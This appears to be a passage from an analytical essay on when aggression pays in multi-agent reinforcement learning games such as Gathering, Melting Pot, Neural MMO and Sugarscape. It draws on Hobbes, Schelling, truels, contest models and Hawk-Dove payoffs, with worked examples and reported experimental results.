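The agent's ordinary income a is F/n and the extra income e is F/(n(n − 1)), so e/a is 1/(n − 1). By the earlier calculation, with a discount factor of 0.99, five steps of aiming and a 25-step removal, tagging is worthwhile only if this ratio is above about 0.23. The ratio is 0.25 for five players and 0.2 for six, so tagging is worthwhile with up to five players. The four-player Gathering in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) would be within that limit if its apples were scarce.

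For the twelve agents of Perolat and colleagues, the fraction is about 0.09. A single hit is enough in their game, so aiming may take less time, but even if it took two steps, the agent would gain slightly less than it lost by aiming. Tagging would be worthwhile only if it took a single step, so the target would already have to be in the line of fire. An agent that shares a pool with eleven others should therefore not go looking for others to tag.

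Perolat and colleagues measured how tagging affects other agents by forming groups from policies that tag and policies that don't. With policies from episode 500, replacing one more tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of both the remaining taggers and the non-taggers, because all of them had been benefiting from other agents' tagging.

By episode 3,000, in groups with more than five non-taggers, replacing another tagger with a non-tagger still lowered the non-taggers' returns but now raised those of the remaining taggers. Taggers also earned more on average than non-taggers in every mixture, which makes tagging the better choice whatever the others do. If every agent follows this incentive, all twelve tag, even though the group's average return would be highest with only five taggers and seven non-taggers.

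The equal-sharing model can't produce this advantage, because in it a tagger gains no more than the bystanders do and also loses the time it spends aiming. In the actual game, the taggers must have kept more than an equal share of the resources they freed.

### Territory

They can do this if competition is local. Dilution depends on how many agents can reach the same apples in time, which may be far fewer than the number on the map. If twelve agents spread evenly over four separate orchards, each has only two competitors. Removing one of them raises an agent's share from a third to a half, so e is half of a, and tagging is worthwhile by a comfortable margin under the same assumptions. In the extreme case, two agents approach one apple with nobody else nearby, which makes the contest for that apple a two-player game.

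Even when competition is local, the gain from removing a rival doesn't last long if other agents move in to take its place. An agent that keeps driving out newcomers avoids this problem and also gains a reason to leave some apples uneaten. In a shared orchard, a neighbour will probably eat any apple left to help more grow, whereas an agent that controls the orchard can expect to harvest the new growth itself. The difference can be large, because at the regrowth rates above, a spot surrounded by more than four apples refills ten times as fast as one with only one or two nearby.

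Perolat and colleagues tested this by arming only one of the twelve agents. It learned to stay in a smaller part of the map and use the beam to keep the others out. It collected more apples per episode than the unarmed agents and generally kept a healthy stock within its territory, while the other eleven exhausted the apples across most of the rest of the map.

Some of this advantage came from being the only agent that could fire, so no other agent could contest the territory. The experiment shows that an individual can benefit from excluding others, but not how much of the fighting among twelve armed agents served to defend territory.

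In a further experiment, all the agents had the beam again, but the walls varied. Three of the maps had the same number and arrangement of apples. One had four regions with a single entrance each, another added two entrances to each region, and the third had no interior walls. Returns were more unequal on maps where it was easier to keep others out. The first agent to learn how to exclude the others could then take most of the apples for a long time. On the basic single-entrance map, this lead eventually disappeared. On a fourth map, where the apples in one region were denser and therefore grew faster, the other agents never caught up. On the maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

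These results support the territorial explanation indirectly, because they measure how unequal the harvest was rather than how many tags were useful. They fit the prediction that an agent gains more from removing others when bystanders can't easily reach the apples this frees up.

The role of distance is clearer in much larger populations. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) simulated worlds with populations that reached more than 60,000 agents. The agents receive no rewards. They reproduce if they gather enough resources, and their offspring inherit slightly altered copies of their networks. Agents that could see their surroundings attacked relatively rarely, but about three quarters of their attacks killed.

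In a population of that size, one death adds almost nothing to each survivor's share of the total food supply, so competition could favour killing only within a small neighbourhood. Even there, agents may attack for food rather than to remove a competitor, because a dead agent's resources drop where it stood and the killer can eat them. Perolat and colleagues' game has no such loot, so it is a better test of whether competition alone is enough to favour attacks.

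### Killing for food in MAgent

The gathering game in MAgent replaces the temporary tag with a permanent kill. The rewards for *Gather*, listed earlier, include nothing for a kill. Kills probably earned nothing in the 2017 original either, since Zheng and colleagues contrast killing with getting reward directly. MAgent does let designers reward kills in other games. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists a "kill_reward" that they can set for each type of agent and a "kill_supply" that restores the killer's health.

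Even without a bonus, an attack can gain an agent far more than the penalty for making it. According to the Farama Foundation, an agent must attack a piece of food five times before it can eat it. Each hit earns a net 0.4 and eating earns 5, so one piece is worth about 7. Killing a neighbour takes one attack, which carries a penalty of 0.1. If the kill secures one piece of food that the neighbour would otherwise have eaten, the gain is about 70 times the penalty, leaving aside the time and danger involved.

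Because of dilution, only a kill close to contested food is likely to bring such a gain. The agents trained by Zheng and colleagues behaved broadly in line with this. They rushed to the food first, and when two came close to each other, they tried to kill each other.

Their short description gives no attack rates, and it doesn't compare scarce food with plentiful food as the Gathering experiment does. Agents in *Gather* also have another reason to attack a neighbour that is about to take their food, because that neighbour could kill them on the next step. In Gathering, a rival can at most keep a player from the apples for a while.

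## Removing a threat before it strikes

An agent that wants nothing its neighbour has can still gain by killing that neighbour, if the neighbour would otherwise have killed the agent. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes separates this motive from the desire for gain. He names three main causes of quarrel among people who live without a common power over them: competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack over slights to their reputation.

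Hobbes thinks the most reasonable protection against others is "anticipation", which means overpowering them until nobody left is strong enough to endanger you. He adds that this applies even to people who would gladly live within modest bounds, because some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Those who only defended themselves would not last long.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether a modest chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side comes to fear what the other side fears, when both players are rational and understand their predicament.

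### The first-strike threshold

Suppose two armed agents meet and each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to attack. The payoff letters from Gathering still work if we replace "tags often" with "attacks":

| | Rival stays peaceful | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays peaceful** | R = 10 | S = 0 |
| **Agent attacks** | T = 8 | P = 4 |

R is above T because killing a peaceful rival takes time and carries some risk but gains the agent nothing. Only the "fear" motive from Gathering remains, because P is above S. The game is therefore a Stag Hunt, also called an assurance game. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), which applies Hobbes to learning agents, cites the philosopher Moehler for the view that Hobbes's state of nature is such a game. On that view, rational people could leave the state of nature without any change to the payoffs, as long as they could trust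 one another.

Let q be the chance, as the agent sees it, that the rival will attack. Staying peaceful then has an expected return of (1 − q)R + qS, and attacking has (1 − q)T + qP. Attacking is better when

q(P − S) > (1 − q)(R − T)

which rearranges to

q > (R − T)/((R − T) + (P − S))

The agent loses R − T by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful, and gains P − S by attacking one that would have attacked. With the numbers above, the threshold is 2/(2 + 4), or one third. If q is 0.2, peace is worth 8 and attacking is worth 7.2. If q is 0.5, peace is worth 5 and attacking is worth 6.

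| Situation | Changed value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | none | 0.33 |
| Attacking is almost free | T = 9.5 | 0.11 |
| A surprised agent often escapes | S = 3 | 0.67 |
| The rival is useful alive | R = 14 | 0.60 |

The formula applies only when R > T and P > S. If T > R and P > S, the agent should attack whatever it believes about the rival. If S > P, as in Chicken, a fight is the worst outcome and the agent should leave a dangerous rival alone. With the Chicken payoffs given earlier, attacking is better only if the rival's chance of attacking is *below* one half.

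A trained agent's estimates for attacking and for holding fire reflect the rivals it met in training, so the share of them that attacked has the same effect as q, even though the agent never calculates q. In the starting case, if more than a third of the rivals that looked a certain way went on to attack, the estimates come to favour shooting any rival that looks like that. Two populations with identical rules and rewards can therefore end up behaving differently, because each agent does better to act like the others when nearly all of them are peaceful or nearly all of them attack.

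### How suspicion feeds on itself

A hypothetical population shows how the multiplier could work. P − S is still 4, but the loss from attacking a peaceful rival, R − T, is spread evenly across players from −1 to 9. Each player knows this distribution but not any other player's R − T. The 10% of players with a negative R − T gain from killing even a peaceful rival, so they will attack whatever they expect others to do.

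The other players have to take that 10% into account. A player that would lose less than about 0.44 by attacking a peaceful rival has a threshold below 10%, so it attacks too, which brings the share of attackers to 14%. Players with slightly higher thresholds then attack as well, and the share rises to 17%, then 18%, and settles at 20%. Half of these attackers would have preferred to leave a peaceful rival alone.

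If the whole range shifts down by half a point, 15% of players gain from attacking a peaceful rival. Each round of suspicion then adds enough new attackers to justify the next, until everyone attacks, including players that would lose 8 by killing a peaceful rival. This happens once about 13.5% of players gain from attacking a peaceful rival. Even the population with 10% would end up with everyone attacking if something first convinced its members that more than half of them were going to attack.

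These steps match Hobbes's argument about people who would be content within modest bounds. Schelling's players would reason through them. Learning agents could go through them during training, as each agent adapts to the attacks it has faced and so changes what its opponents face.

### Which rival to remove

An agent with several rivals also has to choose which one to target. The standard model is the truel, a duel with three players, in which each player has a fixed chance of hitting that all three know. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, traces the problem to Kinnaird in 1946 and notes that the contestants customarily shoot at each other's balloons.

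In a three-way duel, Alice hits her target a third of the time, Bob two thirds of the time and Charles always. They take turns firing one shot each, in that order, until one is left. If Charles gets a turn while all three are alive, he should shoot Bob, because Alice is less likely to hit him on the next shot. Bob can work this out, so he has to shoot at Charles first. If he shot at Alice instead, Charles would certainly kill him.

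Alice fires before either of them and can also miss on purpose:

| Alice's first shot | Her chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| At Bob | 26% |
| At Charles | 31% |
| Into the air | 40% |

If Alice fires into the air, Bob hits Charles with probability 2/3, and she then shoots first in a duel with Bob, which she wins with probability 3/7. If Bob misses, Charles kills him, and Alice has one shot at Charles, which hits with probability 1/3. Her overall chance of winning is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3, or about 40%. If she shot Charles herself, Bob would shoot first in the duel that followed.

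Bob survives with a probability of 38% and Charles with 22%, so the order of survival is the reverse of the order of skill. This does not depend on the weakest player going first. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyses a version in which chance decides who shoots next, and the best response for both weaker players is still to aim at the strongest. According to *Distribution of winners in truel games*, the worst shot can again be the most likely winner.

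Hobbes observed that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by secret scheming or by joining with others in the same danger. Alice and Bob don't need an agreement to act against Charles, because each has a separate reason to shoot him as long as they can tell that he is the best shot. Under self-play, agents tend to be about equally skilled, so one agent would have to be more dangerous because of health, equipment or position. A threatened agent may do best to leave the threat alive for the moment if another agent has a stronger reason to remove it.

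Players in the truel cannot make peace, because only one can win. If all three could put down their guns, they would need another reason to shoot. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that a player who passes gives the opponent no survival-related reason to shoot back.

### Retaliation, deterrence and flight

Passing is risky if the other player shoots anyway, unless the victim can still respond. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling considers a limit on missile numbers in terms of how many missiles would survive the enemy's first strike, since retaliation depends on those. The equivalent in a survival game is an agent that can take a hit and fire back. Suppose this ability lowers T from 8 to 4, because attackers suffer retaliation, and raises S from 0 to 2, because victims sometimes win. The first-strike threshold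 then rises from one third to 6/(6 + 2), or three quarters. In MAgent's *Gather*, one hit kills, so the victim cannot fire back and only a third agent can punish the attacker.

An agent needs no separate motive to retaliate. If it has just been hit, it has strong evidence that the rival attacks, so q is close to 1 and firing back is better whenever P is above S. But retaliation deters learning agents only if they attacked and suffered for it during training.

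Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a suite of games in which trained agents meet unfamiliar bots, some of which retaliate. In one game, players collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, then receive Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs when they interact. The player with the lower payoff is out of the game for 200 steps. One group of bots cooperates until partners have defected on them twice, and another retaliates after a single defection. A lone agent trained to earn as much as possible among these bots earned less when they retaliated sooner, averaging 36.8 with the second group compared with 60.8 with the first.

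Both groups retaliate against everyone they meet, including players that did nothing to them, so once one bot starts retaliating, the behavior spreads and soon all the bots are defecting. Deterrence also stops working near the end of an episode, which lasts 1,000 steps. Leibo and colleagues expect a visitor to do best by cooperating until shortly before the end, then defecting once nobody has time to respond. The same should apply to killing in any survival game whose fixed length the agents can learn.

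Bystanders may also punish an attacker, depending on how they interpret the attack. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, model bystanders who must infer whether an attacker has a grievance against one victim or is starting a campaign against them all. If they infer a grievance, they stay out and the isolated victim surrenders. In the terms used here, one attack raises a bystander's q only if the bystander thinks it could have been the target.

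An agent may not know who the bystanders are. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) considers an agent facing a rival that is certain to attack it at every later step. If nobody else acts, the agent survives an expected 2.63 of three steps by striking and 1.91 by doing nothing. However, an unseen third agent might attack the agent for striking, or might have removed the rival if the agent had held back. Dam proves that striking is the better choice under every possible belief about such agents only if the chance that any of them acts is at most 0.445. With 200 later steps instead of two, the limit drops to 0.039.

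These limits describe a worst case. Above 0.445, holding back is better under some beliefs and striking is still better under others, so the result undermines confident arguments for striking first but doesn't show that restraint is better. If the number of players is fixed, agents can learn how many others there are, which removes part of the uncertainty. But an agent that sees only a few squares around it still can't tell who is about to arrive.

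Agents can often run away too, and can learn to scatter and keep out of each other's range. Suppose that in the starting case the agent can leave safely and earn F elsewhere. Peace and attacking are each worth about 6.7 when q is one third. If F is higher than that, attacking is never the best choice, and the agent should stay while the rival seems harmless and leave when it doesn't. If F is 6, attacking is best only when q is between one third and one half, and the agent should run when q is higher. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) similarly advises residents who face an aggressive bot to defend themselves, or to give up their resources and flee when that is safe and unclaimed resources exist elsewhere.

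A good defensive position can make both flight and first strikes unnecessary. One of the Melting Pot games has rooms of apples that a single player can guard by firing at anyone who comes down the corridor. Anyone's approach serves as a warning, so the guard does not have to guess the intentions of agents across the map. Agents trained there with A3C, a standard learning algorithm, scored an average of 50.6 when playing among themselves. When four of them joined twelve bots that fired frequently, they still averaged 44.0.

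### Agents that learned to attack among attackers

*Territory: Rooms*, another game in the suite, is harder to defend, and eliminated players stay out for the rest of the episode. Nine players start in separate rooms whose walls consist of resources. A player claims a resource by touching it or using a special beam, and 100 steps later the resource begins to produce occasional rewards. A separate zapping beam destroys walls and removes players, and others can then take everything a removed player had claimed. The rules give no reward for zapping anyone, and the players can easily divide the resources peacefully by each keeping to their own room.

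To produce aggressive bots for this game, Leibo and colleagues trained them on the ordinary rewards, alongside other agents that were given an incentive to be extremely aggressive and destructive with the beam. The bots also became fairly aggressive, even though they were not directly rewarded for attacking, but they still focused mainly on claiming territory. *Melting Pot 2.0* describes a bot for an open map that became aggressive in the same way.

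Leibo and colleagues then mixed these bots with agents that had learned the game without them. For agents trained with A3C, the average returns were:

| Agents tested | Average return |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agents among themselves | 236.3 |
| Eight ordinary agents, joined by one aggressive bot | 186.4 |
| One ordinary agent among eight aggressive bots | 27.3 |
| One agent trained among those eight bots | 273.4 |

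An ordinary agent lost almost nine tenths of its return when it moved to the dangerous neighbourhood. The five other kinds of agent did even worse there, with averages between 4.3 and 15.3. A policy that works well among peaceful neighbours can therefore include very little defence. This fits the idea that an agent picks up q from its opponents, because agents that were rarely attacked gained little from learning how to respond.

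The bots' history is more direct evidence that attacking can be learned. They were not rewarded for attacking, so their aggression must have come from the ordinary rewards and the players around them. Safety was probably not their only reason. Leibo and colleagues point out that once a neighbour leaves its room to invade another, it becomes rational to move into the empty space. Violence among neighbours therefore creates chances to gain territory as well as danger. The agent trained among the bots earned more than ordinary agents do in peace, which shows how large that opportunity can be. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the best plan for such an agent is often to wait for a battle and then claim the land of the eliminated players.

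We cannot tell from the returns who fired first, whether the victims had posed any danger, or why a single aggressive bot reduced the average return of eight ordinary residents by a fifth. The bot may have been acting on an outdated q, firing at harmless neighbours because the ones it knew from training were dangerous. Or it may have invaded because poorly defended rooms were worth taking. The two explanations predict different behaviour on a map where the neighbours never attack and extra territory earns nothing. A bot acting on an outdated q would still attack there, while one that responded only to the value of territory would stay in its room.

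## Taking the rival's goods, and what the fighting costs

When a rival dies, everyone nearby benefits, because it no longer threatens them and the food it would have eaten is left for them. But if the rules give the rival's possessions directly to the attacker, bystanders get no share of them, however crowded the map is.

Under the attack condition, p(W0 + L − W1) > dW1 + c, loot (L) can make an attack worthwhile even when a rival's death frees little food for each survivor. Suppose 100 players share a fixed food supply, each with an expected return of 50, and p = 0.6, d = 0.2 and c = 3 as before. Killing one player frees about 0.5 for each survivor. Without loot, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 13, so the attack isn't worthwhile. Loot worth 22 makes it worthwhile, and would still be enough with 1,000 players.

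Loot can also justify an attack when food is plentiful. In the earlier case where W0 was only 55, loot worth 5 was too little to justify attacking, but goods worth 17 would have been enough. A rich rival is therefore a better target than a poor one, although an attacker that only wants to free up food should consider how much the rival eats.

However, abundance can also reduce L, the value of the goods to the attacker. An agent that earns reward only for staying alive gains little from stealing food if it can find just as much on the next square. Loot keeps its value better when agents earn reward for wealth, or when the victim carries something the map doesn't supply, such as armor.

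Some rules also let others take the loot. In the ecological simulation by Bejjani and colleagues, a dead agent's resources fall to the ground, where a neighbour might reach them before the killer does. In *Territory: Rooms*, anyone can claim the land of a removed player.

*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) describes a game in which tribes of simulated animals fetch bricks and can fight each other. Its designer tried the game both with and without a direct reward for the winner of a fight. In a trial version without the reward, the loser dropped any brick it was carrying and could not act for 5, 20 or 50 seconds, so the winner and its whole tribe briefly faced less competition and danger. Most of the animals still did better by fetching bricks than by risking a defeat, and fights were comparatively rare.

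The designer wanted more fighting, so he or she added a direct reward in which the winner gained 1 health and the loser lost 1. This increased fighting. The reward resembles loot because only the winner receives it, but it is also close to a kill bonus because it doesn't depend on what the loser owned.

### The combat rule in Sugarscape

Epstein and Axtell presented Sugarscape, an influential simulation of an artificial society, in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. Agents walk around a grid, gather sugar and use some of it up at every step. An agent that runs out dies. In the version with combat, the agents belong to two tribes, Red and Blue, and follow a fixed rule instead of learning. Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, quotes this rule and translates it into formal logic:

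1. The agent looks in the four main directions, as far as its vision reaches.
2. It ignores squares where a member of its own tribe stands, or a richer member of the other tribe.
3. It values each remaining square at the sugar lying there. If an enemy stands on the square, it adds that enemy's sugar, up to a cap called α.
4. It drops any square where it would be open to retaliation.
5. It moves to the most valuable square left, or to the nearest one if several are equally valuable.
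6. It collects the value it counted in step 3. An enemy on that square dies and never returns.

In Kehoe's version, a square is open to retaliation if an enemy within range of it would still be at least as rich as the attacker after the attacker collects its prize.

Suppose a Red agent has 20 sugar and can see three squares in each direction, and α is 10. These are its best options:

| Direction | Distance | Sugar on the square | Occupant | Value | Result |
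|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 4 | nobody | 4 | safe |
| East | 2 | 3 | Blue with 6 | 3 + 6 = 9 | safe, and the best left |
| South | 2 | 2 | Blue with 15 | 2 + 10 = 12 | open to retaliation |
| West | 3 | 5 | Blue with 30 | none | occupant too rich |

Another Blue, with 35 sugar, stands four squares to the south. If Red killed the Blue with 15, it would have 32 sugar and the Blue with 35 could retaliate. So Red goes east, kills the Blue with 6 and ends up with 29.

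Changing only the cap, α, changes whom Red attacks. With α at 0 or 1, Red goes north and kills nobody. With α between 2 and 13, it goes east. From 14 upward it goes south, because the larger prize brings it to at least 36 sugar, which makes it richer than the neighbour who could have retaliated. A higher cap can therefore make an attack safer as well as more profitable. Under a low cap, some of the victim's wealth can be lost to everyone. Had Red gone south with α at 10, it would have taken 10 of the victim's 15 sugar and the other 5 would have disappeared.

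Kehoe points out that the original rule doesn't specify whether an agent checks for retaliation from its present square or from the one it is considering. He assumes the latter. In the example, Red can't see the Blue with 35 from its present square, so if it had checked from there, it would have gone south and exposed itself. The original rule also doesn't cover what an agent does when every square is open to retaliation. Kehoe has it stay where it is.

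Sugarscape's rule counts the loot and the sugar on the ground, but not the food the victim would have eaten later. Its agents never kill to remove a competitor, although every kill has that effect. Wealth also decides who wins, so the best victim is usually the richest enemy that is still poorer than the attacker. The poorest agents can attack almost nobody. In the attack condition, by contrast, a starving agent had the most reason to risk a fight.

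Sugarscape can't show whether agents would discover looting on their own, because Epstein and Axtell wrote it into the rule. Researchers have since let language models choose whether to loot in similar worlds. Neural MMO is more informative than Sugarscape on this question because its agents learn from reward.

### Looting in Neural MMO

Suarez and colleagues describe the transfer of food and water to the attacker in the 2019 version of Neural MMO, one of each per point of damage, as an incentive to fight. An agent starts with 10 health and uses up one food and one water per step. The three attacks therefore bring the following amounts:

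| Attack | Damage | Food and water taken per hit | After one step's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee, at close range | 10 | 10 of each | +9 of each |
| Ranged | 2 | 2 of each | +1 of each |
| Mage, which also freezes the target | 1 | 1 of each | 0 |

A single melee hit kills a healthy agent and brings as much food as two forest squares and as much water as two stops at a pool. Once eaten, a forest square takes 40 steps on average to grow back. Attacking doesn't use up a move, so the attacker can keep foraging in the same step. For a few steps, an agent that keeps landing ranged hits can even take more supplies from its victim than it uses.

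The amount an attacker takes depends on the damage it does, and the victim's health limits that amount to about 10 of each resource, much like a cap of 10 in Sugarscape. An agent with 30 food is therefore no better a target than one with 15. In their final experiments, Suarez and colleagues also made attacks automatically hit the agent with the lowest health. These experiments give little evidence about whether learning agents would pick out rich victims.

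The rules for looting changed in later versions. In *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020), Suarez, Du and colleagues write that combat lets agents "pilfer resources from their target", but don't give amounts. Fighting now also builds skill, which makes later attacks more accurate and more damaging, so attackers gain more from combat than what they loot.

According to the same paper, an agent has to weigh the lower risk of foraging against the greater reward of attacking its neighbours to pilfer their resources and "cull the competition". An attack can therefore bring loot and also free resources by removing a rival. Here the designers are describing incentives they see in the rules, not reporting which of the two leads a trained agent to attack.

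*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) repeats the wording about pilfering and culling. It also describes equipment, which comes from scripted characters. Some of these characters hunt players, some only defend themselves and some run away. A player that defeats one can gain armor, which helps it fight other players.

Agents rewarded only for surviving first learned to forage, then to fight one another, and finally to target the characters that run away. These characters don't fight back, but they still provide combat experience and equipment. This fits an instrumental explanation well, because the agents moved towards the victims that offered the most gain for the least danger.

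Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023), in *Neural MMO 2.0*, describe fighting enemies to gain armor and tools. "Enemies" could mean scripted characters, other players or both. Agents in this version can also trade on a shared market, so they may benefit more from leaving a neighbour alive than agents in the 2019 version did.

### How much of the prize a fight uses up

The attack condition treats the cost of attacking, c, as a fixed number. In a real fight, how much effort is worthwhile depends on how hard the other side fights. Economists study this with contest models, in which each side's spending determines its chance of winning. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define conflict as a situation in which the parties pay for inputs that work against each other, whereas in most economic models inputs work together.

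In a standard version, which *The theory of contests* sets out, two players compete for a prize V. If one spends x and the other y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y). Its expected gain is

V × x/(x + y) − x

A player should keep spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when

V × y/(x + y)² = 1

The players are identical, so x equals y in equilibrium and the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1. Each side therefore spends V/4, and together they spend half the value of the prize.

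With a prize of 40, each spends 10. The table shows why neither can do better if the other does the same:

| Own spending | Chance of winning | Expected winnings | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 33% | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 15 | 60% | 24 | 9 |

If both players spent nothing, each would win half the time and gain 20 on average. But a player that spent 1 against an opponent that spent nothing would win for certain and gain 39, so it isn't stable for both to spend nothing.

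That result depends on the formula for the chance of winning. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares it with one based on the *difference* between the two sides' spending. Suppose that under the difference formula, spending 1 when the rival spends 0 raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 51.25%. On a prize of 40, this adds 0.5 to the player's expected winnings but costs 1. If each further unit adds even less, both players do best by spending nothing. Peace is therefore easier to sustain in games where a small advantage rarely decides a fight.

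Players waste more of the prize when more of them compete for it. A formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that each of k players gains V/k² under the first model. Four players competing for 40 spend 30 in total and gain 2.5 each, while ten players spend 36 in total. The losses also rise when spending has a stronger effect on who wins. If the two players' chances depended on x² and y² instead of x and y, together they would spend as much as the prize is worth.

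Loot makes the result worse for the pair as a whole, because one of them already owns the prize. Suppose a raider attacks an owner who has 40 sugar. Each spends 10 on the fight and wins the 40 half the time, so each nets 10 on average. The raider therefore gains 10, while the owner, who would have kept all 40 in peace, loses 30. Freed food can feed a survivor that would otherwise have starved, but loot only changes hands, and the effort spent taking and defending it is lost.

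In a survival game, an agent that fights may lose time, health or a good position for gathering food. Agents can still have such losses in a version of Neural MMO where attacks don't use up moves, for example if they avoid a rich patch of forest to stay out of range. *Economics of Conflict* notes that weapons can also serve as a deterrent or bargaining tool without open conflict. A count of kills would not include what agents give up because of such threats.

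### Hawks and Doves

In the contest model, both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins. In Hawk-Dove, a classic model from evolutionary game theory, only the loser of a fight is injured. Two players meet over a prize worth V. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize, and the loser suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by C.

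With V = 40 and C = 100, the average payoffs for the player in each row are:

| | Opponent is a Hawk | Opponent is a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (40 − 100)/2 = −30 | 40 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 20 |

A single Hawk among Doves earns 40 per encounter instead of 20, so Hawks spread. Once they are common, they mostly meet each other and do worse than the Doves. The two strategies earn the same when the share of Hawks, h, satisfies

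h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V = (1 − h)V/2

which gives h = V/C. Here, 40% of the population are Hawks. A Hawk earns 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 40 = 12 and a Dove earns 0.6 × 20 = 12. A population of Doves would have earned 20 each.

Only 16% of encounters are between two Hawks (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), but those fights cause the whole loss of 8 per player. Doubling the prize to 80 raises the share of Hawks to 80% and the share of encounters that turn into fights to 64%, so the average payoff falls from 12 to 8. If the prize exceeds the loss from injury, everyone does best as a Hawk.

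When V is below C, the game has the same structure as Chicken, and greed is the only motive to attack. A V/C of 40% could mean that 40% of the population always fights, or that every agent fights in 40% of its encounters. Agents that share one neural network can only do the second, perhaps by fighting when they are healthy and giving way when they aren't.

*Agent based evolutionary game dynamics* adds a third type, the Retaliator, to the Hawks and Doves. The only evolutionarily stable mix, one that a small group playing differently can't invade, is half Hawks and half Doves. The formula above gives the same mix when the harm from injury is twice the value of the prize. This mix is stable under many learning rules if any agent can meet any other, but it may not be stable on a grid where agents meet only their neighbours. Most survival games use such grids, so V/C is at best a rough guide to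 how many of their agents will fight.

### Foragers and fighters in Neural MMO

The 2021 Neural MMO paper gives some idea of what fighting costs a population. Suarez and colleagues compared agents that only forage with agents that can also fight, on small maps with up to 256 agents and on large maps with up to 1,024. They tested both learned policies and scripted bots:

| Map and type of agent | Foragers' average lifetime | Fighters' average lifetime | Kills per fighter |
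|---|---|---|---|
| Small, learned | 132 | 52 | 1.00 |
| Small, scripted | 252 | 77 | 0.69 |
| Large, learned | 356 | 57 | 0.96 |
| Large, scripted | 3,224 | 426 | 0.71 |

The foragers killed nobody because their models didn't include combat, not because they had learned restraint. The table compares a world without fighting to a world with it, and each type played only among copies of itself. Every kill has one killer and one victim, so an average of about one kill per agent suggests that other players killed nearly all the learned fighters.

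The learned fighters might also have been worse at finding food, since they had more to learn. Training was less stable on large maps, where fighters trained on small maps even outlived those trained on large ones. The scripted bots help rule this out as the whole explanation, because both kinds search for food in the same way. The fighter also estimates its neighbours' strength, attacks those it judges weaker and runs from stronger attackers. In a population of fighter bots, the average lifetime fell by more than two thirds on small maps.

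The 2019 experiments seem to show the opposite. Suarez and colleagues put populations trained with combat into the same world as populations trained only to forage, with combat enabled. All the combat-trained populations "handily" outperformed the foragers, but the researchers mention this as a sanity check and give no numbers.

Together, the two results look like a social dilemma in which everyone lives longer if nobody fights, but fighters beat foragers. In the notation used for Gathering, the 2021 lifetimes show that R, the result for foragers among foragers, is greater than P, the result for fighters among fighters. The 2019 tournament shows that T is greater than S, meaning that fighters do better than the foragers they live among.

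A social dilemma also requires greed (T > R) or fear (P > S), and neither follows from T > S. With R = 132 and P = 52 from the small maps, two sets of invented values for the missing numbers lead to opposite answers:

| | T | S | Do fighters beat foragers? | Best choice among foragers | Best choice among fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 100 | 60 | yes | forage | forage |
| Second case | 150 | 30 | yes | fight | fight |

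In the first case, fighting shortens everyone's life, but the victims' lives more than the fighter's. Only the second case is a social dilemma.

The two experiments also differ too much to combine in a single payoff matrix. By 2021, the reward had changed from 1 for every step alive to −1 for dying, and the game had gained skill levels, equipment and scripted characters. The 2019 foragers had also trained in a game that ignored all attacks, so they had no reason to learn to fight or keep their distance. Their inexperience may explain their defeat as much as the value of fighting does.

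The scripted bots from 2021 can be compared within one version. In tournaments where different policies share a world, the fighting bot has a skill rating of 1500 and the foraging bot 900, on a scale where a gap of 100 means winning 95% of the time. These ratings again only compare T with S. They rank policies by average reward, which could be survival or an achievement score, and an achievement score can include points for defeating other players.

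The 2021 training results are better evidence for a dilemma. The agents were rewarded only for survival, and their average lifetime rose as they learned to forage, then fell as they learned to fight. The learning rule reinforces an attack according to its effect on the attacker's own survival, so the fact that they learned to fight suggests that fighting helped the individual at that stage, even as it shortened the average life.

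To confirm this, researchers could place a single fighter among foragers and a single forager among fighters, and compare their lifetimes with R and P. They would also need a bot that runs from attackers but never attacks. The scripted forager ignores other agents, while the scripted fighter sometimes flees, so some of the fighter's advantage may come from running away.

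## Scoring rules that reward or punish kills

Designers can also make killing worthwhile by paying for it directly. A kill bonus b enters the attack condition next to the loot:

p(W0 + L + b − W1) > dW1 + c

A large enough kill bonus can make an attack worthwhile even when the agent would otherwise be worse off with the rival dead. Suppose an agent expects 50 with a trading partner alive and only 30 without it, and there is no loot. With p = 0.6, d = 0.2 and c = 3 as before, a bonus of 42 is enough to justify attacking the partner.

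The bonus can also determine whom an agent attacks. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a battle among four groups in which a kill earns 80, 90 or 100 points depending on the victim's group. Group A earns the most for killing D, D for killing C, C for killing B and B for killing A. An agent that dies loses 1 point.

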